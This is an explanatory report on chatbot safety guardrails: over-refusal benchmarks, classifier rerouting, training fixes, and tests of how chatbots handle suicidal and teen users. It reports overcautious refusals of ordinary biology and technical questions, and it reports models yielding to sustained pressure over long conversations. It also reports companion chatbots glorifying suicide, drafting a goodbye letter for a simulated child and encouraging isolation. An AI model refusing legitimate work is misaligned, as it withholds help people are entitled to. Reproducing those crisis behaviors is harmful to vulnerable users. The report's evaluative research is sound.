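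OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports progress on both errors. Its main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of difficult test conversations in which the model's answer and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. A model that refused everything would presumably score perfectly, so OpenAI also plots how well models handle harmful requests against how helpful they are on legitimate ones. Astra did better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and was less likely to add unnecessary or judgmental warnings. Like OpenAI's earlier tests, these use deliberately hard cases, so the scores don't measure how often Astra fails in ordinary use.

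Newer models do not always improve on both measures. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

### What the filters add

Anthropic and OpenAI both measured these rates without the classifiers that screen conversations in their products. Those classifiers can block far more than the model does.

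When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found refusal rates of almost 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Another group of testers found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on a benchmark of long assignments.

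Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because the model could have helped someone make a biological weapon. The company knew this would also block people who wanted to understand a symptom or a lab result, but chose it over delaying the launch by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier switched users to a weaker model about 85% less often for biology questions.

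Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, and that the company also moved the boundary to let more harmless questions through. These changes correspond to the better classifier and the higher threshold in the made-up example. Anthropic says the classifier still "generally" catches dangerous requests but doesn't say how many it misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from greater accuracy and how much from moving the boundary.

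Switching to a weaker model is milder than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer. For someone asking about a blood test, the weaker model may be nearly as good. Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one counting the weaker model's answers and one counting every switch as a failure. A company could lower its reported over-refusal rate by not counting the switches.

Companies can also set different thresholds for different users. OpenAI trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and to apply tighter limits to anyone it believes is under 18. Anthropic lets vetted scientists apply for access with fewer biology restrictions. Both approaches concentrate refusals where the risk is higher, but they depend on knowing who the user is. Some people with legitimate questions, such as the widow asking about her husband's drugs, have no program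 to apply to.

### Teaching a model to refuse less often

If the training examples cause needless refusals, changing those examples should make such refusals less common. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the typical refusal into a stock apology ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and an explanation of why the request is dangerous. They trained copies of four small models on the same 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary ones, changing only the form of the refusals.

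The table shows results for two of the models. The harmless requests, which sound alarming, come from XSTest, and partial refusals count as refusals. The harmful requests come from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark.

| Refusals used in training | Llama: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Mistral: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
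| Apology and explanation | 61% | 2% | 51% | 0% |
| Apology only | 52% | 2% | 44% | 1% |
| Explanation only | 29% | 6% | 25% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the harmful act | 20% | 5% | 17% | 8% |

Removing the apology from the training responses roughly halved the needless refusals. A model trained with apologies refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while one trained only on explanations explained how and still declined to help blow up a house. Moving the apology from the start of the training response to the end cut Llama's needless refusals from 61% to 40%. One likely reason is that a model writes from left to right, so once it has written "I'm sorry, but", it will almost certainly refuse.

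The models also answered slightly more of the harmful requests. MaliciousInstruct has only 100 requests, so the increases amount to a handful of answers, but they appear in both models. On tests in which attackers try to trick the model, the versions trained only on explanations did about as well as those also trained with the apology. Kim and Kim call overall safety comparable, which seems fair, although a company with a billion users would want a much larger test before accepting even a small increase in harmful answers.

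Developers usually mix general questions and answers in with the refusals to stop a model from refusing everything. Xue and colleagues kept the refusals but replaced the general questions with their cleaned-up versions of the harmful requests, paired with helpful answers, so that the model saw the same wording with and without the harmful intent. They tried this on a version of Llama 3 that had already had its safety training removed.

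| Training | Harmless requests refused (average of five tests) | Attacks that succeeded (average of three tests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 83% |
| Harmful requests plus about 22,000 general examples | 90% | 0.5% |
| Harmful requests plus 248 cleaned-up examples | 29% | 4% |

The model refused 96% of school math problems with the general examples and 1% with the cleaned-up ones. According to the paper's text, the method brings refusals below their level before safety training, but its results show them above that level on almost every test. The method greatly reduces the damage done by crude safety training but doesn't eliminate it, and it lets somewhat more attacks through.

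Other researchers change how the model represents requests internally. Lu and colleagues add a stage before safety training that separates the model's representations of harmful requests from those of similar but harmless ones, so that a model trained to refuse the first kind is less likely to refuse the second. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that one Llama model's representations of the two kinds were distinct in its middle layers but increasingly overlapped in its deeper layers, closer to its output.

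They also examined gradients, the directions in which each training example pushes the model's parameters. Harmful examples all push in much the same few directions, toward refusal. For a harmless lookalike, Chen and colleagues therefore take its gradient, *g*, and subtract the part that lies along those directions, *Pg*:

adjusted gradient = *g* − *Pg*

The model can then learn to answer the harmless lookalike without this training getting mixed up with its training to refuse. Combined with a step that separates the two kinds of request, this approach reduced over-refusal by up to 14% more than the next-best method, in relative terms, and improved safety by up to 1.2%.

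All these experiments used small open models, mostly with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, and simple safety training that left them refusing far more than any leading product does. They are good evidence about why needless refusals occur and that developers can reduce them with few resources, but poor evidence about whether the same methods would lower a rate already below 1%.

### What over-refusal benchmarks leave out

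Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest in 2023, when safety tests mostly counted harmful answers and a model that refused everything could score very well. XSTest has 250 safe questions, many of which use words with a double meaning, such as "killing" a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench, released in 2024, used language models to generate about 80,000 harmless requests that sound harmful, which made it possible to compare models on a much larger scale.

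Both benchmarks gave developers a way to measure over-refusal, but XSTest has become too easy. In the audit, Qwen-2.5-72B, a model from 2024, made no errors of either kind on it. Its questions are also public, so developers can train on them. Lu and colleagues trained their model on 250 harmless-sounding prompts from XSTest and then listed XSTest among their tests, so a good score on it would be weak evidence of how the model handles new questions.

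More basically, these benchmarks count refusals without measuring the consequences. Refusing to explain the signs of an overdose to someone whose friend won't wake up could lead to the friend's death, yet it counts as one error, the same as refusing the Python question, which delays a programmer by a few seconds. A more useful test would weight refusals by the harm they could cause and by whether the person could easily find the answer elsewhere.

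Benchmarks also cannot count questions that people never ask. Someone who gets a lecture after mentioning self-harm may avoid the subject or take it to another chatbot. The first chatbot's over-refusal rate could then fall because the people it used to refuse have stopped asking. Researchers would have to follow users over time to find out how often this happens.

People also disagree about what is harmful. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 refused to name a dose for injecting a drug but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's graders flag such answers as harmful because of the practical detail, even though many of the answers discourage drug use. A needle exchange worker might consider the same answer good practice and count a refusal as the error. Much of Fable 5.1's harmful compliance rate could therefore reflect a disagreement about drug policy.

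The two judges in the audit had the same difficulty. They agreed almost perfectly on how often models over-refused (a correlation of 0.990), but much less on how often models complied with harmful requests (0.356). One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate on ToxiGen at 0.11%, and the other put it at 1.12%. One of the researchers then read 50 cases where the judges disagreed, and reported agreeing with one judge in 47 of them and with the other in 41. These counts can't both be right, because the researcher could agree with at most one judge in each case.

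## How well do guardrails hold up in realistic conversations?

Anthropic's refusal figures for Claude come from tests in which a grader scores the model's answer to a single message. The conversations in the lawsuits often went on for weeks or months. Multi-turn tests are closer to these because they score a chatbot over a whole conversation, usually with a scripted or simulated user. Researchers published several large multi-turn tests in the fall of 2026. In these tests, the leading chatbots nearly always suggested outside help when a user first said outright that they were thinking of suicide, but did much worse when the user only hinted at it or turned the help down.

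### What a single question misses

Longer conversations are more likely to contain a failure simply because they have more replies. If a chatbot gave a harmful reply 1% of the time, independently of its other replies, 63% of conversations with 100 replies would contain at least one.

The replies aren't independent, because a model writes each one after reading the conversation so far, including any concessions it has already made. The user's meaning may also be clear only from several messages together. Someone might mention giving their dog to a neighbor, and twenty messages later ask for help wording a letter to their sister. Neither message is alarming by itself, but together they may suggest that the user is considering suicide. A test that sent them separately would count a helpful answer to each as a success.

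Users also answer back. A grader who scores only the first reply is in effect assuming that the user takes the advice in it.

### Fifty replies later

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a model respond to a harmful request while a second copy played a user who kept pressing for an answer. One request was for specialized medical advice and the other was about building weapons. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled every reply safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of replies to the medical request that it labeled safe.

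| Model | First reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | 85% | 38% | 15% |

Every first reply to the weapons request was safe, but only 36% to 44% of the 51st replies were. For both requests, about 70% of the decline came within the first six replies, so a fairly short multi-turn test would have detected most of it.

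The models' replies kept getting worse even after the simulated user's messages became milder. Salmani and Lewis think a model may be following its own earlier concessions, though they caution that a classifier can rate a message harmless when it still serves the original aim.

These are small models, and few real people press a harmful request fifty times, so the percentages are poor evidence about ChatGPT or Claude. The effect probably runs in the same direction in other models, since OpenAI has acknowledged the same weakness in its own safety training.

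### When the user turns down help

Many people confide in a chatbot because they don't want to talk to anyone else, so they are likely to refuse a crisis referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to such refusals, using 2,550 scripted conversations run in September 2026 with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The simulated user opened with one of 15 statements adapted from a standard suicide-risk scale, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help (a crisis line, a clinician or a friend), the user declined, up to ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

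All 17 chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. A test that checked only for these recommendations would have found almost no difference between the chatbots.

The researchers then measured persistence, the number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending outside help. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 9.94 out of 10, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01. Eight chatbots, nearly half of the total, stopped recommending help after the first refusal at least half the time. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis line numbers to a user who might have been suicidal. When the user preferred to keep talking to Claude, it replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked whether the user was safe but did not mention outside help again.

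Gemini scored highest for persistence and Claude lowest, but more persistence is not clearly better. Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly repeated its recommendation. After the change of subject, it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which was nearly as persistent (8.17). The four Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Repeating a hotline number is not obviously better than giving it once and continuing to check that the person is all right. Repetition might also drive users out of the conversation or teach them to skip the part of the reply that contains the hotline. Nepal and colleagues note that nobody has tested which approach gets more people to seek help.

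The chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80), which could deepen the isolation that led the user to the chatbot. Courses that train ordinary people to help someone who is suicidal teach them to find out what is keeping the person from getting help and to work on that. The chatbots asked what stood in the way in only 173 of the 8,818 replies in which they urged outside help.

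How long the chatbots kept encouraging a user to seek help depended much more on the chatbot than on how much danger the user was in. A user who intended to act on suicidal thoughts got, on average, only 1.26 more rounds of encouragement than one with a passive wish to be dead. The chatbots distinguished between the two better after the change of subject, when the odds of recommending help again were about ten times as high for the user who intended to act.

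The newer version persisted less in all five product lines where the researchers tested two consecutive versions. Persistence fell by about half in both of OpenAI's lines, dipped slightly for Gemini Flash and stayed near zero for Claude. The researchers couldn't tell why. Developers may have been training chatbots to leave out needless warnings, and a second mention of a hotline can look like one. If so, the same change might count as progress on an over-refusal test and as a decline here.

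A conversation like this could add about 11 referrals to Google's total in California's yearly count and one to Anthropic's, although it is unclear which company's chatbot helped more.

### SAFE-Teen

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play teenagers who react to what the chatbot writes, unlike scripted users, who all refuse in the same words. Twelve clinicians helped design the test. In each of its 106 scenarios, a teen gradually reveals a problem over up to 20 exchanges. When a conversation reached a turning point, such as the chatbot suggesting that the teen tell a parent, the researchers copied it and had the teen react differently in each copy, for example agreeing in one and refusing in another. Because the copies were identical up to that point, the researchers could see how much the teen's reaction changed the chatbot's behavior.

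This produced 983 versions of the scenarios and 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. In about half of the conversations, the researchers told the chatbot that the user was between 13 and 17 and instructed it to put safety first, avoid encouraging emotional dependence and direct teens in immediate danger to crisis support. They based these instructions on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then graded the conversations on 22 criteria.

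| Criterion | Failure rate, no added instructions | Failure rate, teen-aware instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic and sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The instructions worked best when they told the chatbot to avoid something specific. They had no measurable effect when a teen only hinted at suicide, presumably because a chatbot that misses the hint won't apply them.

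Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they produced before replying, which helps explain the failures. When the reasoning missed a risk, 66% of replies failed the relevant criterion. When it noted the risk but did not plan everything the criterion required, the failure rate was only slightly lower, at 58%. The rate fell to 14% when the reasoning also planned all the required steps. Some of the chatbots noticed a risk but deliberately skipped a step, almost always because the teen had already refused help. The same may have happened in many of the conversations that Nepal and colleagues ran.

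Chatbots also failed more often when teens pushed back. Without the teen-aware instructions, emotional pressure after a refusal raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse and 11.8 points on mental health diagnosis. With the instructions, the increases were 4.0 and 9.9 points. When teens declined outside help, the failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the instructions and 1.6 points with them.

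The 43.3% overall figure counts a criterion as failed if a chatbot fails it in any of a scenario's roughly nine versions, so it is not the share of conversations that went wrong. Mock and colleagues found that, without the instructions, the failure rates were about 20% for teens who accepted help and 24% for teens who declined it. With the instructions, both rates were about 13%. A failure can be a missing question or a diagnosis that the chatbot should not have offered, and is not necessarily a harmful reply.

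However, a reply that met only part of a criterion did not count as a failure. For emotional dependence, the share of fully adequate results rose only from about 4% to 18%, much less than the drop in failures suggests.

The choice of chatbot affected failure rates more than the instructions did. Rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash without the instructions, and from 7.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash with them. The version of Gemini Flash released between 3.6 and 3.8 was the most persistent chatbot in the refusal audit, which is another reason not to treat persistence as a measure of safety.

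### Companion chatbots in a crisis

Both of those studies tested models directly, not through the apps that people use. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested six products through their public interfaces. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. A language model played six kinds of user, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, each of whom either had suicidal thoughts or was planning to act on them. The researchers ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

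GPT-5.4 labeled each reply for nine harmful behaviors, including glorifying suicide, steering the user away from other people and taking the place of professional care. A reply could show more than one. The table gives results for five of the eight versions tested.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors | Average number, user with suicidal thoughts | Average number, user with a plan |
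|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Five or more harmful behaviors occurred in 86.7% of conversations with Character.AI's "Bully Cheerleader", 35.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.0% with Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest share. Nearly half of the conversations with Claude still included at least one harmful behavior.

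GPT-5.5 became more careful when the user had a plan, while Grok and the companion apps in the table became much worse. In 71% of the companion apps' conversations with a user who had a plan, at least one reply glorified or normalized suicide, encouraged the user to go further or gave harmful instructions. Liao and colleagues call the companion apps' harm "crisis-agnostic", but that is hard to reconcile with their finding that Replika's average tripled.

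Recognizing a crisis can do little to stop a chatbot from behaving harmfully. GPT-5.4 judged that Grok had recognized the risk in 85% of its conversations, but Grok behaved harmfully at least five times in almost the same share of conversations.

The exact numbers are uncertain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviors, but their review did not test whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. Two of the experts disagreed with the definition of taking the place of professional care, the behavior that rose most when companion apps' users had a plan. GPT-5.4 may also have flagged more in those conversations because they were more explicit, but that can't fully explain the rise, since GPT-5.5's count fell. The gap between 10% and 92.5% is also probably too wide for labeling errors to explain.

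Two of the simulated users were teenagers. Character.AI bars under-18s from such conversations, so its results for these two users apply to teenagers who get past its age checks.

### OpenAI's before-and-after figures

OpenAI has tried to address risk that emerges slowly. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes two changes. The company trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation. It also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about a conversation when there is a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can use these notes in later chats, but OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time.

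In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% on suicide and self-harm and by 16% on harm to others. In tests where the risk emerged over several conversations, they improved by 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI deliberately built these tests from difficult cases.

OpenAI did not give the rates before or after the change. A 50% improvement could mean a rise in safe responses from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and the second would leave a quarter as many failures as the first. Because the rate after the update can't exceed 100%, the rate before it can't have been above 67%. ChatGPT was therefore failing at least a third of the time in long conversations about suicide and self-harm before the update.

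The summaries could also make ChatGPT wary of someone who has done nothing wrong, particularly if they contain mistakes. They averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's evaluations. The company also found that, in ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses made with the summaries and those made without them.

The outside evidence on OpenAI's models is mixed. Without the added instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate in SAFE-Teen, but newer versions of OpenAI's chatbots gave up sooner when a user refused help.

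### Testing the teen protections

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched settings, instructions, classifiers and other features for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised "stronger built-in safety protections" and said new system cards would include tests for under-18s.

The advocacy group Common Sense Media had already been testing ChatGPT on teen accounts that summer, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts in all. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. On the accounts of simulated 13-year-olds, ChatGPT's responses to those 201 changed as follows:

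| Response included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Hotline referrals for suicide and self-harm fell from 88% to 77%, and those for depression from 63% to 3%. Before the launch, virtually all of these ChatGPT responses also asked at least one question, often a safety check such as whether the teen felt faint. Afterward, only 13% asked any.

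Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, largely because its referral rate fell below the required 95% for three of the five most serious kinds of harm. The group's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the threshold is so high because a single miss can be fatal. But reviewers judged many answers sound in substance. For instance, ChatGPT declined to set a minimum calorie count for a girl with an eating disorder and repeatedly told her to talk to her mother and see a pediatrician.

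Much of the gap between the 74% for any resource and the 99.7% in the refusal audit comes from definitions. Nepal and colleagues counted a suggestion to talk to a trusted person as a referral, while Common Sense Media left it out of the 74%. By the broader definition, ChatGPT would have scored at least 94%. Common Sense Media's prompts also covered many conditions besides suicide. More referrals are not always better. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, though the psychiatrists thought none of them needed one.

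#### Parental alerts

To find out what triggers an alert to a parent, the testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent account. They explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. A separate account, which the testers used for weeks, produced two alerts over 450 prompts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Before the launch, a similar account had produced two alerts over 990 prompts. One arrived three hours after the first crisis-level message, and the other arrived three days after.

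Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) doesn't show a success rate of two in 450, because only 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, and a parent might not want a separate alert for each one. However, the testers kept discussing suicide after the alert about it, and the parent heard nothing more.

OpenAI told Common Sense Media that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent links an account, and added this to its help pages. OpenAI said in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of the testing may have been over before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, but did not say how many. The group receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies,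 which makes a harsh verdict on ChatGPT somewhat more credible.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on an account's history of troubling conversations, not on how serious a single message is. That may be right, but the accounts that produced alerts had also been linked for much longer than most of the new ones, which could explain the alerts instead. Alerts about eating disorders also went live only on September 10, partway through testing. A better experiment would link a dozen accounts, use them only for homework for a month, and then send a message disclosing a crisis from each one.

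To check ChatGPT's age prediction, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about middle school, puberty and needing a ride from their parents. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13 but never switched an account to the teen version. A teenager who lies about their age may therefore get none of the new protections.

#### "Safety Not Found"

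*Safety Not Found*, published in November 2026, followed up *Fake Friend*, the same campaign group's 2025 test of ChatGPT with simulated 13-year-olds. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the group judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful, and 82% when testers used simple techniques to get around its safeguards. ChatGPT recommended ways to self-harm and wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old. It also failed to alert parents in almost all cases.

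The letter is especially troubling because one of the best-known allegations against OpenAI is that ChatGPT offered to help Adam Raine write one. The group's testers apparently reproduced this failure more than a year after his parents sued.

*Fake Friend* found 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) harmful (Education Week, 2025). The fall to 41% is weak evidence that ChatGPT improved, because a change in the prompts could also have lowered the rate.

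These tests and OpenAI's own measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The intended safe response in difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm | Up 50%, from an undisclosed rate |
| Common Sense Media | A hotline, professional or medical resource, when psychiatrists thought a crisis resource was needed | 77% before the launch, 74% after |
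| *Safety Not Found* | Harmful responses to simulated children | 41%, or 82% with attempts to get around safeguards |

All three results could be accurate. ChatGPT may have become better at connecting a late message to an earlier one, while its replies became shorter and less likely to name a hotline. The two outside groups contradict each other on one point. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT "did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm, eating disorders" in its tests, while the campaign group reports that it did. Different prompts may explain this, since Common Sense Media's were meant to imitate ordinary teenagers, and a campaign group looking for failures has good reason to push harder. A parent would want to know about both kinds of failure, but the 41% figure is a share of prompts the campaign group chose, so it can't be read as a share of children's conversations.

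### Simulated users, AI judges and bare models

Exposing suicidal teenagers to an untested chatbot would be unethical, so nearly all these tests use simulated users. For SAFE-Teen, clinicians rated the simulated teen "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but no teenagers reviewed it. A language model may be more articulate than a frightened teenager, or quicker to mention things the teenager would leave out, which would make the test easier for the chatbot. It may also keep pushing long after a real person would have closed the app, which would make the test harder. Clinicians' audits of real conversations avoid this problem but require access to them.

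These tests measure whether a chatbot follows what clinicians consider good practice, not whether users get better or worse, because the users are simulated. The refusal audit shows that clinicians have little evidence about what good practice is.

AI judges can grade tens of thousands of conversations, and they are reliable on simple questions but less so on harder ones. In the refusal audit, two judges agreed 98.6% of the time on whether a reply recommended outside help. SAFE-Teen's judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 decisions, but most of those were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. On the 58 decisions about how well the chatbot had responded, agreement was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Small differences between chatbots could therefore come from the judge, but a drop from 54% to 15% is almost certainly too large for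 that.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also tended to refuse legitimate requests. It would not read the other chatbots' saved reasoning, so Mock and colleagues had to use the older Sonnet 5 for that part of the study.

SAFE-Teen and the refusal audit both tested the models through programming interfaces, which leave out the filters and instructions that companies add to their apps. This can make a chatbot look more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's tests, for example, the claude.ai instructions alone prevented most of Fable 5.1's harmful answers. SAFE-Teen's results with the teen-aware instructions are probably a better guide to what happens on a teen account, while its results without them are probably a better guide to what happens when a teenager poses as an adult.

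An app's features can also cause problems. One of Common Sense Media's testers posed as a teenager who heard voices and hadn't slept for four days. ChatGPT interrupted that conversation with a prompt to choose which of two responses the user preferred. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it displayed a request for an App Store rating.

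## Do stronger guardrails reduce harm to people?

A guardrail prevents an injury only if it makes the chatbot's answers safer, the safer answers change what some users do, and that change keeps somebody from getting hurt. There is less evidence for each successive step. Many tests show that guardrails can make answers safer, and research on crisis lines gives some idea of how people respond to such answers. But no published study appears to have measured whether a chatbot guardrail changed the number of people who injured themselves or others.

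Most evidence on safer answers comes from simulated users, such as the simulated teenagers in the SAFE-Teen test by Mock and colleagues. The best evidence from real conversations is an audit of Ash, the mental health chatbot whose detection rates appear in the earlier calculation about rare events.

### The Ash audit

Ash has two layers of protection. The first is the conversational model, which its maker, Slingshot AI, trained on anonymized psychotherapy data. If the model detects a risk of suicide or self-harm, it should give the user a crisis line. The second layer is a separate classifier that monitors what the user writes. A fast program flags messages that might be worrying, and a slower language model checks them. If the slower model also flags a message, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

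The classifier and the conversational model can each catch what the other misses. One user had invented a code of shapes and colors in which red meant "about to do it". The classifier missed the coded messages, but the conversational model recognized them and gave crisis resources.

Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model separate from Ash checked each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Psychologists then read the conversations that this model flagged but Ash's classifier did not.

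| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The language model flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Ash's classifier had already caught | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists read | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Ash gave no crisis resources despite the risk | 3 | 0 |

The December numbers are lower partly because the researchers sent a conversation to the psychologists only if at least three of four checks flagged it. In September one flag was enough, which gave the psychologists more reading than they could keep up with.

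The classifier alone would have missed 80 conversations with a real risk, but the conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of them, which is good evidence for using both.

The other three involved self-injury, not suicide. In one, the user typed the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" near the end. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the last, Ash never mentioned a hotline but calmed a user who wanted to self-harm, and the user later left feedback saying the urge had gone away.

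The audit counts that last conversation as a failure, though it may well have prevented an injury. The 77 successes are conversations in which Ash provided crisis resources. Giving someone a hotline number is not an outcome in the medical sense, which would be something that happened to the user. Nobody knows whether any of those users called a hotline or what they did that night.

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 misses in 800 flagged conversations, but the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those conversations. Among the 80 real cases that the classifier missed, the conversational model failed in 3, or about 4%.

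This method can find only misses that the language model flagged, so clinicians also read the random sample of 600 conversations. Six of these contained a risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. When a study finds no failures in *n* tries, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, so Stamatis and colleagues give an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.50%.

That bound is a share of all conversations, and only about 1% of them involved a risk. A miss rate of 0.50% would therefore mean failing half of the people who needed help. A chatbot that failed 39% of at-risk users would still have a 5% chance of getting six out of six right.

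Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot, and the company helped fund the research of a fifth. The researchers do report the misses and most of these limits. They also acknowledge that they measured Ash's behavior, not its clinical effect, and that outcome studies are still needed.

Ash's caution may get in the way of people who are already looking for help. Stamatis and colleagues asked several models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, without the extra safeguards of the finished products. When they asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly 25% of the time and GPT-5 did so 93% of the time. But asking gently why someone wants to know could be good clinical practice.

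### From a hotline number to a phone call

Websites were showing people crisis lines long before chatbots did, and the research on them suggests most people don't call. For 16 days in 2019, Americans who searched Google for certain suicide-related terms could see an ad for the national hotline. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) reports 16,505 views, 664 clicks and 101 calls, about one call for every 163 views. Many searchers were probably not suicidal, so the share of people in danger who called could be higher. There was also no comparison group, and some callers might have found the number anyway.

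Search engines also display a notice with a hotline number. In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) found that 38.6% of people who clicked on the notice later searched for suicide again, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't click, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Hong Kong and Taiwan, where Google showed the notice and Bing did not, users of the two search engines were about equally likely to search for suicide again. Cheng and Yom-Tov found no sign that the notices do harm, and concluded that any beneficial effect on people's searches is small. However, their data would not show whether people dialed the number without clicking on the notice.

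Unlike a notice, a chatbot can respond when someone is reluctant to call. Two trials have tested simple, automated versions of such a response.

The first trial involved Koko, an app on which users support one another. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app. Koko's classifiers and moderators later judged that 1,580 of them had written a post suggesting a crisis. Everyone in this group saw a list of crisis services. One version also asked how likely they were to use the services, and only 21.8% said "very likely". Users who gave any other answer could pick a reason for their reluctance and read a short response to it. For example, those who feared that a call would bring the police could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of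 cases.

People who received this extra help reported using crisis services 23% more often than those who didn't. But only 41.3% of the 1,580 people answered the follow-up questions, usually about 11 hours later, and the researchers could not check their answers. One of the three researchers co-founded Koko.

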